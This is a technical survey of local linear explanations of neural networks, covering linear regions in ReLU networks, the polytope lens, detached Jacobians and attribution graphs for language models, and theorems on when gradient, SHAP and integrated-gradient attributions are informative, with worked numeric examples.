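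In the ripple, the noise is real but has almost no effect on the output. In a network open to adversarial attack, the same averaging could remove a slope that an attacker can exploit. One way to avoid hiding such a slope is to report the spread of the gradients along with their mean. The VarGrad method measures this spread by computing the variance. For the two-unit network at (1.00, 1.01), the slope for x1 would be reported as −0.89 with a standard deviation of 2.0. A reader could then see that the averaged gradients differ even in sign.

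## Region-wise linear descriptions of image and language models

Averaging replaces the exact gradient with one that describes a wider neighborhood. Black and colleagues instead propose keeping the exact linear map of each region and explaining a network through groups of regions with similar maps. They call this the polytope lens, after the geometric name for a flat-sided shape.

### Regions as units of meaning

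Researchers usually interpret a network by looking at single units or at directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer. A single unit can respond to unrelated things, such as the one Black and colleagues show in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Directions often have cleaner meanings, but only over a limited range. In a linear network without biases, doubling all the activations in a layer doubles the class scores without changing the predicted class. But in InceptionV1, scaling up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar changes the prediction to cheetah, because units in later layers switch on or off.

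Region boundaries are where units switch on or off, so they seem a natural way to describe where a direction keeps its meaning. Black and colleagues therefore apply regions to hidden layers as well as to the network's input. They treat one layer's activations as the input to the rest of the network and record which later units are on. For one late layer of InceptionV1, this input has 40,768 numbers.

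There are far too many regions to interpret one at a time, so the proposal depends on the expectation that nearby regions "share similar affine transformations, and therefore similar semantics". The argument is that two regions with a common boundary differ in the state of only one unit, so their maps should be close unless that unit has unusually large weights. By the same reasoning, the distance between two maps should roughly increase with the number of units whose states differ.

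The argument depends mostly on the condition about large weights, because assuming that no weights are unusually large is nearly the same as assuming that the slope jumps are small. Depth also matters, because gradient shattering can make two maps very different even if only a few units per layer differ.

### What the polytope experiments measured

Black and colleagues clustered tokens (words or pieces of words) by their activation patterns in the language model GPT-2 Small, measuring the distance between two tokens as the number of units in different states. In the early layers, one cluster held "http" and "https". In later layers, clusters grouped tokens by broader meaning, such as different words for groups of patients in medical trials. Clustering the activations themselves gave similar groups in GPT-2 and InceptionV1, and most clusters appeared to have a single meaning.

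The grouping by patterns is a little surprising because a pattern doesn't record how large the activations are. But a long list of on/off states confines the activations to a small part of the space, as Black and colleagues point out, so similar patterns usually come from similar activations. The clusters may therefore reflect little more than similar activations having similar meanings.

Another experiment measured boundary density between pairs of images as the number of units in different states divided by the distance between the two activation vectors. In the trained InceptionV1, pairs from the same class had fewer boundaries per unit of distance than pairs from different classes, and the untrained network did not show this pattern. The gap was small (the chart's axis starts at 80% of the average) but statistically clear, and it was larger in layers closer to the output.

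A third prediction, that the predicted class would change where boundaries are dense, held only in part. When the researchers scaled an activation vector, the boundaries were densest about halfway between the vector and zero. Scaling the vector up also changed the class, often in places with few boundaries. They suggest that a large activation vector can move a long way in later layers even if the map applied to it changes little.

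These tests all examine activation patterns, and none compares the linear maps. Multiplying the outgoing weights of a unit in the last hidden layer by a thousand would enlarge its slope jumps without moving any boundary, so the clusters and densities would stay the same. Black and colleagues mention in a footnote that two maps could be compared by subtracting one weight matrix from the other and taking the square root of the sum of the squared entries, but their experiments do not use this measure. For the two-unit network used throughout, it gives the jump of 5.7 found earlier.

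In the fourth layer of GPT-2 Small, the researchers used a standard factorization method to find 64 directions, which mostly had one meaning each, whichever cluster of patterns a token belonged to. The researchers infer that the maps across all of the layer's regions must be similar "to some extent". This evidence is indirect, because they read the meanings from the text that produced the activations, whereas the maps describe what later layers do with those activations.

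The prediction can also vary widely within a region, even though every input there shares one set of weights. Zhang and Wu searched the regions around 1,000 handwritten digits for points that the network would assign to other classes. In one fully connected network, a region contained points from 8.8 of the ten classes on average. When the same design was trained with a learning rate ten times larger, the average was 1.1. Most of these points are probably not recognizable digits, since the farthest one in each region was on average a distance of about 24 from the original image, and opposite corners of the input space are 56 apart.

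### Comparing the weights of neighboring regions

Zhang and Wu compared the weights directly and found that the gradients in the regions around a digit image were very similar to the gradient at the image. They repeated the test on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, which reached about 70% accuracy. The results were similar, except that dropout (switching off random units during training) now lowered the similarity somewhat, as batch normalization did. They plot the distributions of the similarities but give no averages.

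The longest step away from an image had a Euclidean length of 0.2, with pixel values from −1 to 1. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, that is 0.007 per pixel, slightly less than one brightness level in an image file. The experiment supports the expectation that immediate neighbors have similar maps in networks of three to four hidden layers, but two different photographs of the same object are much farther apart than these steps.

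Sattelberg and colleagues compared maps across a whole dataset by clustering them. They trained four networks on MNIST and computed the local affine map at each of the 60,000 training images. Even in the simplest network, less than 1% of the images shared a region with another image. For each of the ten outputs, they sorted the maps into a fixed number of clusters and averaged the maps within each cluster. To classify a test image, they computed its map, found the nearest average for each output and used these averages in place of the exact map.

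| Average maps per output | One hidden layer | Small convolutional | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.0% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 86.8% | 67.7% | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 86.4% | 96.6% | 81.7% |
| 10,000 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 93.8% |

With one average map per output, the classifier is an ordinary linear model. For the network with one hidden layer, it still classified 87% of the digits correctly, so that network's gradients must have a lot in common across all images. For Inception-v3, the most accurate of the four networks, it did no better than guessing, because the maps differ so much between images that what they share doesn't help tell digits apart. Using ten averages per output raised accuracy to 96.6%, so the maps appear to fall into a small number of families.

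That recovery is partly due to the procedure, because choosing the nearest average requires the image's exact map, which is computed from the full network. The choice of average can also carry information about the digit. Accuracy can miss differences between maps, since two maps can give the highest score to the same class while weighting many pixels differently. For ResNet-152, even 10,000 averages per output left about five percentage points of accuracy unrecovered.

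Sattelberg and colleagues also tested whether one network's maps can be used to predict another's. They fitted a single linear transformation from the maps of one network to those of another, then classified the test digits with the transformed maps. Accuracy was 98.4% from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3 and 88.7% from Inception-v3 to the network with one hidden layer. They caution that this may not be surprising, since all four networks learned the same task, and that MNIST is already nearly linear.

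### What a run of small jumps adds up to

The similarity of neighboring linear maps doesn't determine how far an explanation stays valid, because small changes in the weights can add up as an input moves across many boundaries. Suppose a straight line through input space crosses 100 boundaries, and each changes the slope along the line by 0.1. If all the changes have the same sign, the slope changes by 10. If the signs are random, the total change is typically about 1, because it grows with the square root of the number of boundaries. If the signs alternate, the total change is zero.

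*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* measures the combined effect on the output by plotting the network's output along the straight line between two inputs. If the network were linear, the plot would be a straight line between the two end values. The area between the actual plot and this line, which the paper calls absolute deviation, measures how far the network is from linear between the two inputs.

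The tent map T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 between x = 0 and x = 1. It has two regions on this interval and a deviation from linearity of 0.5. The function x + 0.01 T10(x), where T10 is T applied ten times, has 512 times as many regions (1,024), but its deviation is 100 times smaller (0.005).

The experiments measured the number of regions and the amount of bending along 1,024 paths in trained 8-layer convolutional and 18-layer residual networks. Each path started at a training image, passed through shifted copies of it and came back, so it stayed near realistic images. An algorithm found the regions along each path one boundary at a time, because sampling at fixed intervals can skip small regions. Paths with more regions did not reliably bend more, and the rank correlation between the two measures was between −0.15 and 0.27, depending on the network and its training.

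Region counts were also inconsistent on harder tasks. The researchers replaced between 20% and 100% of the training labels with random ones, which forces a network to learn a more irregular function. Deviation was higher than in the networks trained on correct labels on at least 99% of the paths in both designs. The number of regions rose on 78 to 100% of the paths in the residual network, but on almost none in the other network.

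The last experiment widened the residual network step by step, with 20% of the labels random. The number of regions kept growing. Deviation and test error both peaked at the width where the network first fitted every training label. Deviation then fell, which is the basis for the paper's claim that neighboring regions become more similar in larger networks.

That reading is plausible, but the measurement doesn't establish it. Deviation depends on outputs, so it can be tiny even when neighboring slopes differ greatly, as in the ripple, where they are −9.24 and 11.24. Wider networks could bend less because their jumps are smaller, which would make an explanation more stable, or because larger jumps cancel more completely, which might make it less stable. Distinguishing the two would require comparing the weights.

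### Why language models have no linear regions

All of these measurements rely on regions of input space where the network is exactly linear, and current language models have no such regions. These models are transformers, which alternate between attention and feedforward layers. Attention layers add information from earlier tokens to each token, and feedforward layers process each token separately.

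Three components prevent a network from being linear within each region. Most recent models replace ReLU with smooth activation functions such as GELU or Swish, whose slopes change continuously. Attention multiplies each token's value by a weight that determines how much of it to use, and both the value and the weight depend on the input. Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size, so doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged.

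Black and colleagues clustered activation patterns in GPT-2 that record which units have a positive input. Because GPT-2 uses GELU and attention, these patterns do not each correspond to a constant linear map. Black and colleagues note that their account still needs to be extended to attention and to smooth activations, whose boundaries are blurred.

### Freezing a language model at one prompt

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, obtains a linear map for a language model anyway, by fixing every nonlinear part at the value it takes for one particular prompt. Swish shows how this works. It is defined as

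```
Swish(x) = x × sigmoid(x)
```

where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = 1 the sigmoid is 0.731 and the output is 0.731. If one treats 0.731 as a constant, the function becomes 0.731 times x, which is linear and gives the right output at x = 1.

Golden does the same to the other parts. The feedforward layers in Llama 3 multiply a Swish term by a linear term, and he freezes the Swish term. In normalization he freezes the divisor, and in attention he freezes the weights, which leaves a weighted sum of values. The models he uses mostly have no bias terms, so no constant remains. The whole model then becomes a sum of matrix multiplications, one per token:

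```
y = J_0 x_0 + J_1 x_1 + ... + J_k x_k
```

Here x_i is the embedding of token i, the list of numbers that represents it, and y is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Golden calls the matrices J_i the detached Jacobian. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, and "detached" refers to the command that makes the gradient calculation treat a value as a constant. In Llama 3.2 3B, an embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each J_i has about 9.4 million entries.

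On the test prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", multiplying the matrices by the embeddings reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about 10^−6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^−3 in 16-bit arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian, with nothing frozen, did not reproduce it. The method worked on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, and the largest model tested was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. It needs no retraining and does not change the predictions.

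### Exact at a point, without a region

Freezing a component resembles fixing an activation pattern, which sets the factor of each ReLU to 1 or 0. The ReLU factor stays constant throughout the region, so the frozen map is also the true gradient there, whereas the sigmoid factor changes as soon as x changes.

| x | Swish(x) | Slope with the sigmoid frozen | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.928 |
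| −2 | −0.238 | 0.119 | −0.091 |

At x = −2, the frozen slope has the wrong sign. Raising x slightly lowers the output, but the frozen map predicts an increase. A detached Jacobian can therefore reproduce the output exactly for its prompt but incorrectly predict the effect of even the smallest change to that prompt.

Golden says that the map is nearly exact only at the prompt itself "and not in the local neighborhood", and that a short distance away the matrices would be extremely different. He adds that this matters less for language, because a prompt consists of discrete tokens and nobody feeds the model a slightly altered embedding. That is fair, but people who want an explanation often want to know what would happen if a word were different, and swapping a word moves the input much farther than a small step.

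Exactness at a single input is also a weak test. For any nonzero input vector x and any output y, the matrix y xᵀ / (x · x), where xᵀ is x as a row, maps x exactly to y. Matching the network throughout a ReLU region is a much stricter test, because only one map gives the right output at every point in the region. The small error confirms that the calculation traces the model's arithmetic correctly, but it doesn't show that the matrices are the right explanation.

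The choice of what to freeze also matters. For example, the function f = x1 × x2 outputs 6 at (2, 3).

| What is frozen | Weights on (x1, x2) | Weights times inputs, summed |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | (0, 2) | 6 |
| x2 | (3, 0) | 6 |
| Nothing (true gradient) | (3, 2) | 12 |

When a model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, freezing either one reproduces the output exactly, but the two frozen versions attribute it to different inputs. Attention is one example, since it multiplies attention weights by values. With the attention weights frozen, the map shows what each token contributed through its value but omits how the tokens determined the weights. If a word matters mainly because it directs attention to another word, the map attributes most of its effect to the other word.

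### Low rank and borrowed maps

Golden found that the matrices have very low rank, meaning that a few directions account for almost all of their effect. He used the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each pair with a strength. He summarized the strengths with the stable rank, the sum of their squares divided by the square of the largest. A matrix with strengths 10, 1, 1 and 1 has four directions but a stable rank of 103/100, or about 1. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the map from the input up to a given layer was lower for deeper layers.

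The strongest directions often corresponded to recognizable words. Llama 3.2 3B continued the prompt with "most". Its input directions matched words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and its output directions matched "most" and "one". A layer-by-layer analysis of the models found unintelligible words in the early layers and words about bridges and San Francisco in later ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B predicted "Golden", and Qwen 3 8B predicted "only".

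Some of this follows from how the matrices are constructed. They must add up to the output vector for this prompt, so if a few output directions dominate, they must combine into something close to the predicted word. The output for a single prompt could also always be reproduced with a rank of one, as the formula above shows, so a low rank at one prompt does not reveal how many directions the model uses across all prompts. The input directions and the intermediate layers are more informative, because nothing in the method forces them to match words related to the prompt.

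If one prompt's map described a general rule, it would also work on other prompts. Golden tried something close to this to steer the models. He computed the map up to an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of a different prompt, and mixed the result into that prompt's own activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Given a prompt about a visit to New York, Gemma 3 12B described a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

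These are pilot results with one example per model, but they suggest that the map mostly encodes the content of its own prompt. Applying it to a second prompt introduced the bridge even where it made little sense. This is useful for steering, but the map would be wrong as an explanation of the second prompt, much as the gradient from one region would be wrong in a distant one.

### Attribution graphs and interventions

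*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) also describes a language model's computation on one prompt by holding parts of it fixed. It freezes the attention weights and normalization divisors, as Golden does, but replaces the feedforward layers with a trained substitute, whose features are mostly inactive and easier to interpret than individual units. Because the substitute is imperfect, the method adds correction terms for the prompt that make the output match the original model's. With the attention weights and divisors frozen, each feature's input is a linear function of the earlier features, the token embeddings and the correction terms. An attribution graph shows how much each of these contributes as arrows, leaving out the weak contributions.

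As in Golden's method, the match with the output is therefore built in, because the correction terms guarantee it for the prompt in question, however poor the substitute is. The graph also implies causal relationships, which the researchers can test in the original model by suppressing or boosting a feature and checking whether later features and the prediction change as expected.

In their best-known example, the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Texas are an intermediate step to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered Sacramento.

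An intervention like this moves the model away from the point where the linear account is exact, so the frozen map is no longer guaranteed to be accurate. Changing x from −2 and observing the output would reveal that the frozen slope of Swish has the wrong sign, while reproducing the output at x = −2 would not. The intervention's result supports the arrow from Texas to Austin for changes of that size on that prompt. It gives less support to the arrow's exact weight, since many weights would lead to the same answer, and none to the frozen attention weights, whose origin the graph does not explain.

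## When a gradient at one point says anything about the function

A frozen map of a language model is exact at a single prompt, while the gradient of a ReLU network is exact throughout a linear region. But someone given only the gradient doesn't know how far that region extends. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove that, for large classes of functions, this person learns nothing about the function beyond its output at that input.

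### Ruling out functions

Suppose a function f belongs to a known class F, such as all linear functions or all decision trees of depth three. Knowing its output at an input x0 rules out every function in F with a different output there. Günther and colleagues call the remaining set F_predict. Knowing the explanation of that output also rules out every function in F_predict with a different explanation at x0, which leaves F_explain.

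Explanations can easily rule out a few functions, but doing so is often useless. A decision tree is constant except where it splits the input space, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. A zero gradient at x0 rules out only the trees that split exactly at x0, and moving the split slightly gives a nearly identical tree that is not ruled out. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if F_explain has lower Rademacher complexity than F_predict.

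Rademacher complexity is a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. Draw n inputs at random and label each +1 or −1 by a coin flip. For each function, multiply its output at every input by that input's label and take the mean. Then find the highest mean that any function in the set reaches, and average it over many draws:

```
R(F) = average over draws of
       max over g in F of (1/n) × [ s1 g(x1) + ... + sn g(xn) ]
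```

Here s1 to sn are the labels. A set with only one function has complexity 0, because the coin flips cancel on average. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the complexity is at most 1, and a set reaches 1 if, for any labels, it contains a function that matches them.

For lines through zero with slopes between −1 and 1, suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With one random input x, the best line has slope 1 or −1, depending on the label, and scores |x|. The average score, 0.5, is the complexity of this set of lines. If the gradient shows that the slope is 0.3, only one line remains, so the complexity drops to 0 and the gradient is informative. An explanation that only repeats the output would leave the complexity at 0.5, even though it is perfectly faithful.

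### Large classes and small ones

Günther and colleagues assume that every small patch of the input space has some chance of containing a random input. Their results for gradients depend on what one knows about the function in advance.

| Known about the function | Explanation | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Gradient | Yes |
| Differentiable, within ε of a linear function | Gradient | No |
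| Differentiable | Gradient | No |
| Differentiable, limited slopes | Gradient | No |
| Differentiable, limited slopes and curvature | Gradient | Yes |
| Differentiable, limited slopes | Gradient with a certificate of local stability | Yes |

The negative results all use the same construction. Given any function g in F_predict and n random inputs, some small ball around x0 contains none of the inputs, because none coincides with x0. A new function can equal f in the inner half of the ball and g outside the ball, with a smooth transition in between. It has the same gradient as f at x0 and the same outputs as g at all n inputs. So F_explain can fit any random labels as well as F_predict can, and the two classes have the same complexity.

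The second row of the table covers functions like the ripple x + 0.01 T10(x) with its corners rounded off. The ripple's slope at one point gives no information about the straight line it follows. Limiting the slopes does not help much. Joining the patch to g may then change the outputs by about the slope limit times the width of the patch, but the patch can be made narrow enough to keep this change as small as one likes.

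The gradient becomes informative if it also cannot change too fast. Suppose that over any distance r it changes by at most βr. If f has slope s at x0 in the direction of its gradient, then a step of length r in that direction raises the output by at least

```
s r − β r² / 2
```

which is positive as long as r is below 2s/β. With s = 1 and β = 10, the output must rise for every step shorter than 0.2. All functions in F_explain rise in a cone around that direction. There is some chance that all n random inputs fall in the cone and get the label −1, in which case a function that falls there fits better. F_predict contains such functions (for example, f turned upside down around its value at x0) and F_explain does not, so its complexity is lower. When the gradient is zero, a similar argument works with a function that has a nonzero slope.

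If there is no guarantee for the whole function, a guarantee for the neighborhood of x0 is enough. Günther and colleagues call a gradient locally stable if there are numbers r and δ such that, between any two points in the ball of radius r around x0, the gradient changes by at most δ times the distance between them. With some probability, all the random inputs land in this ball, and then the previous argument applies.

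### Adding a kink to a ReLU network

ReLU networks with slope jumps fit none of these rows exactly. They are not differentiable at region boundaries, and no finite β limits their curvature. But the patching argument carries over, and four extra units are enough. Let w be a small positive number and define

```
bump(t) = −ReLU(t + 2w) + 2 ReLU(t + w) − 2 ReLU(t − w) + ReLU(t − 2w)
```

The function bump(t) equals t between −w and w, returns to zero at −2w and 2w, and stays at zero beyond those points. Its absolute value never exceeds w. To give a network any desired gradient at x0, we can add bump(d · (x − x0)) to its output, where d is the desired gradient minus the current one. This adds d to the gradient at x0 and leaves the output there unchanged.

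The two-unit network f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 4 ReLU(x1 − x2) has gradient (1, 1) at (1.00, 1.01). With d = (−4, 4) and w = 0.00001, the enlarged network has gradient (−3, 5) at that point, although its output differs from f by at most 0.00001 at every input.

The bump changes the output only in a thin strip through x0. As w shrinks, the strip narrows until it contains none of any given set of random inputs. So for the class of ReLU networks of any size, the gradient at one point is not informative about the function. If outputs must stay between −1 and 1, two more units can clip them.

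The result depends on having spare units. In a class of networks with a fixed number of units, the bump uses four units that could otherwise help fit the random labels, so the gradient may count as informative. For a network with thousands of units, any drop in complexity would probably be very small.

### What the region margin adds

The bump counterexample works only because the region's boundary is unknown. Günther and colleagues prove that if the regions are known in advance, a gradient is informative over the piecewise linear functions on them. The output and gradient at x0 determine the function throughout x0's region, just as they would for a linear function. In a ReLU network the regions depend on the weights, so a user learns them only if the explanation includes them, as OpenBox does with its inequalities. A region margin gives less information, but it still guarantees that the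 gradient is constant in a ball around x0, which amounts to a certificate of local stability with δ = 0.

How much this adds is easy to calculate for the class of all ReLU networks with outputs between −1 and 1. Without an explanation, the class can match any labels, so its complexity is 1. Once the gradient and the region are known, the outputs inside the region are fixed and the coin flips there cancel on average. Outside, the network can still do anything. If a random input falls inside the region with probability p, the complexity is therefore

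```
1 − p
```

whatever the value of n. With one feature spread evenly between −1 and 1, x0 at zero and a margin of 0.5, it falls to 0.5. With a margin of 0.0006, the median in the ordinary MNIST network measured earlier, it falls only to 0.9994.

With many features, the drop is much smaller. In that MNIST network, all 10,000 test images lay in different regions, so none of the about 50 million pairs shared one. This suggests that the region around a typical digit contains less than one digit in ten million. Its gradient is still informative under the definition, because any drop in complexity counts, but an explanation that covers so few digits is hardly useful for predicting how the network treats others. A user who sees the margin at least knows not to rely on the weights beyond it.

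Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition gives a yes-or-no answer, not a degree. They consider functions whose gradient changes at a rate of at most β. They note that β = 0 gives the linear functions, which the gradient describes completely, while letting β grow without limit gives all differentiable functions, for which the gradient is uninformative. They don't know which values in between allow a practically useful explanation. Accurate image classifiers with low curvature exist, so limiting curvature does not by itself make a class of functions simple in the everyday sense.

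### Trained networks may be better than the worst case

Training makes some functions in a network's class more likely than others, and nothing about training favors putting a sharp kink exactly at the input a user asks about. If, for example, the sign of the gradient matches the effect of raising a feature by 0.1 in 95% of trained networks, then a positive gradient is good evidence that raising the feature by that amount will raise the output. Rademacher complexity ignores how likely each function is, because it depends on the best fit that any function in the class achieves, even if training rarely produces that function.

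The function class F in this framework can incorporate such knowledge. Günther and colleagues defend working with classes, arguing that learning theory has made more progress that way than by measuring the complexity of single functions. But someone then has to state which smaller class contains the trained network, and nobody has a convincing description of that class for ReLU networks. The high similarity of gradients around handwritten digits suggests that the class is much better behaved than the worst case, at least for small networks.

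Another limit is the kind of data. Günther and colleagues set up their analysis for tabular data, though they maintain that it also applies to images. The analysis assumes that a random input can land anywhere, which is doubtful for images if realistic ones lie near a data manifold. The patching argument hardly needs this assumption, but the positive results depend on it because their proofs require random inputs to land close to x0, in directions where the gradient makes a difference.

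Günther and colleagues argue that explanations at different points should constrain each other, because every practical method computes its explanation from the function's behavior in some wider area. This is their reply to another possible objection, that an explanation should account for one decision and was never meant to reveal the function. They conclude that these methods in their current form are hard to reconcile with the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. That judgment is as much legal as mathematical, and it implies at least a modest requirement that a developer would have to vouch for the simplicity of the model or the stability of the explanation.

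### Attributions that compare with a distant baseline

Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is also not informative over decision trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP, like integrated gradients, uses the model's behavior far from the input and so might be expected to avoid a problem caused by tiny kinks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) reach a related conclusion in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* by asking whether a user can answer a particular question about the model, such as whether raising a feature will raise the output.

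Their theorem covers every method with two properties. Completeness is the sum rule that integrated gradients obeys. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both. Here is an example with one feature, baseline 0 and input 1:

```
f(x) = x
g(x) = 1.5 ReLU(x) − 2.5 ReLU(x − 0.8)
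```

The functions f and g are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input x = 1, so by completeness the attribution is 1 for both. But at x = 1, f has slope 1 and g has slope −1. A user who takes the positive attribution to mean that raising x raises the output would therefore be wrong about g.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if a class of models includes enough piecewise linear functions, as large ReLU networks do, then for any behavior near the input and any attribution, some model in the class has both. They also bound how well any rule can use the attribution to tell which of two kinds of local behavior a model has. The rule's lowest probability of being right across models with the first kind, plus its lowest across models with the second, is at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

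The plain gradient does better on small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues state that at a sufficiently small distance it always distinguishes a model that is sensitive to a feature from one that is not. For a single ReLU network, this is true inside the region margin. But their formal statement fixes one distance for a whole class of models, which fails if the class contains networks with arbitrarily small margins. For example, a network that is flat at x but rises steeply just beyond it has the same gradient at x as a constant function.

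The coin-flip theorem covers the worst case, but the same paper also gives average results. For the models ax^n − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and the input at 1, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models, given a suitable baseline. In the paper's experiments, ten networks were trained on each of eight datasets, some tabular and some images, and one feature at a time was changed by up to 10% of its range. On both kinds of data, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the better direction of change about as well as guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables. No method clearly beat guessing on images, where changing one pixel by that much may well cross several boundaries.

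They recommend stating the question and querying the model directly. They already did this in their experiments, using 20 altered copies of each input per feature to establish the right answers. For a user who cares about changes of a known size in a few features, querying takes less work and is more reliable than interpreting a gradient. It is less practical for someone who doesn't yet know which of 150,000 pixel values to ask about.

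### Advice that has to jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, show that an explanation must sometimes be unstable to give useful advice. They consider a user who can change the input by a distance of at most δ and wants to raise the output by at least τ. An attribution is "recourse sensitive" if, whenever such a change exists, the attribution vector points toward one, whatever the vector's length. They prove that for some continuous functions, no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous in the input.

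Their proof idea uses f(x) = x², but it works equally well for the two-unit ReLU network

```
f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|
```

Let δ be 1 and τ be 0.5. For inputs below −0.25, only a move to the left gains enough, so the attribution must be negative. For inputs above 0.25, only a move to the right gains enough, so the attribution must be positive. Between these values either move works, but a continuous attribution must be zero somewhere in that range, and a zero attribution gives the user no direction.

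The exact gradient of this network is −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x, so it correctly describes how the output changes with x everywhere except at x = 0, where it is undefined. The jump in slope is an advantage here, because SmoothGrad replaces it with a gradual change through zero and so understates the slope near x = 0. In the ripple, the jumps make the gradient less useful because each slope holds only for a tiny step.

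Fokkema and colleagues also describe a website that rejects a profile picture if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. The score is the squared difference between their average brightnesses. If the averages are equal, the user can fix the picture by making the background either lighter or darker, but the gradient is zero at every pixel.

A conflict like this affects everyone near the switch, because each of them has a near neighbor who receives different advice. Fokkema and colleagues would put usefulness ahead of stability when the two conflict. They also suggest giving users the full set of directions that work. Someone near zero would then see both options, and someone moving away from zero would lose one without the other reversing. The conflict disappears if the inputs with the desired outcome form a convex set, as they do for a linear classifier, because the attribution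 can then point to the nearest of these inputs, which changes continuously.

### Guarantees for a whole neighborhood

One way to make a linear explanation cover more than a single point is to certify that the gradient is constant in a tiny ball around it. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) instead look for the linear function that works best across a neighborhood. They describe each case by yes-or-no features, coded +1 and −1, such as whether an applicant earns at least 65,000. An explanation is a list of weights w with at most k nonzero entries that satisfies w · x = f(x), so it is exact at x. In one example, the explanation splits a customer's 8% interest rate into −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 points for a short credit history.

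The user decides how local the explanation should be through a number σ. Random neighbors z of x arise by flipping each feature independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ), which is 50% for σ = 0 and 12% for σ = 2. Koriche and colleagues define two errors over these neighbors:

```
fidelity error   = average of (w · z − f(z))² / 4
relevance error  = average of (f(x) − f(z))² / 4, over neighbors with w · z = w · x
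```

The fidelity error measures how well the linear function predicts the model's output. The relevance error measures how much the model's outputs differ on cases that the explanation does not distinguish from x. It is harder to compute, and finding the explanation that minimizes it is intractable in general for ReLU networks because this combines a search over sets of features with a count over exponentially many cases.

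They therefore minimize the fidelity error and prove that

```
relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error
```

Among neighbors with w · z = w · x, the linear function predicts f(x), so the two squared differences are the same. Averaging over only these neighbors can increase the average by at most a factor of one over their probability. They include every neighbor that keeps all k features with nonzero weights, so their probability is at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. With k = 5 and σ = 2, the factor is at most 1.9, so a fidelity error of 0.01 guarantees a relevance error below 0.02. With σ = 0, the bound on the factor rises to 32 and the guarantee is nearly useless.

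Because the neighbors differ from x in whole features, kinks narrower than that don't affect this explanation. The guarantee also requires only the model's outputs, whereas computing a region margin requires the model's weights. However, the guarantee holds on average over the neighbors, not for each one. If the model behaves erratically around x, no set of explanation weights has a low fidelity error, so the bound is weak.

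In experiments by Koriche and colleagues, both of their algorithms consistently had lower relevance error than LIME. LIME sometimes had lower fidelity error, which they attribute to the fact that it doesn't have to match the model's output at x. Requiring an exact match at one input can therefore make a linear explanation slightly less faithful to the model across the neighborhood.

The bound limits the error of each explanation but not the difference between two explanations. Suppose the output is the average of two features, both features equal +1, and the user allows only one nonzero weight. Putting a weight of 1 on either feature gives the exact output at this point, and both choices have the same fidelity error. In a slightly different model, the better choice could switch between two similar applicants, and their explanations would then have no feature in common.
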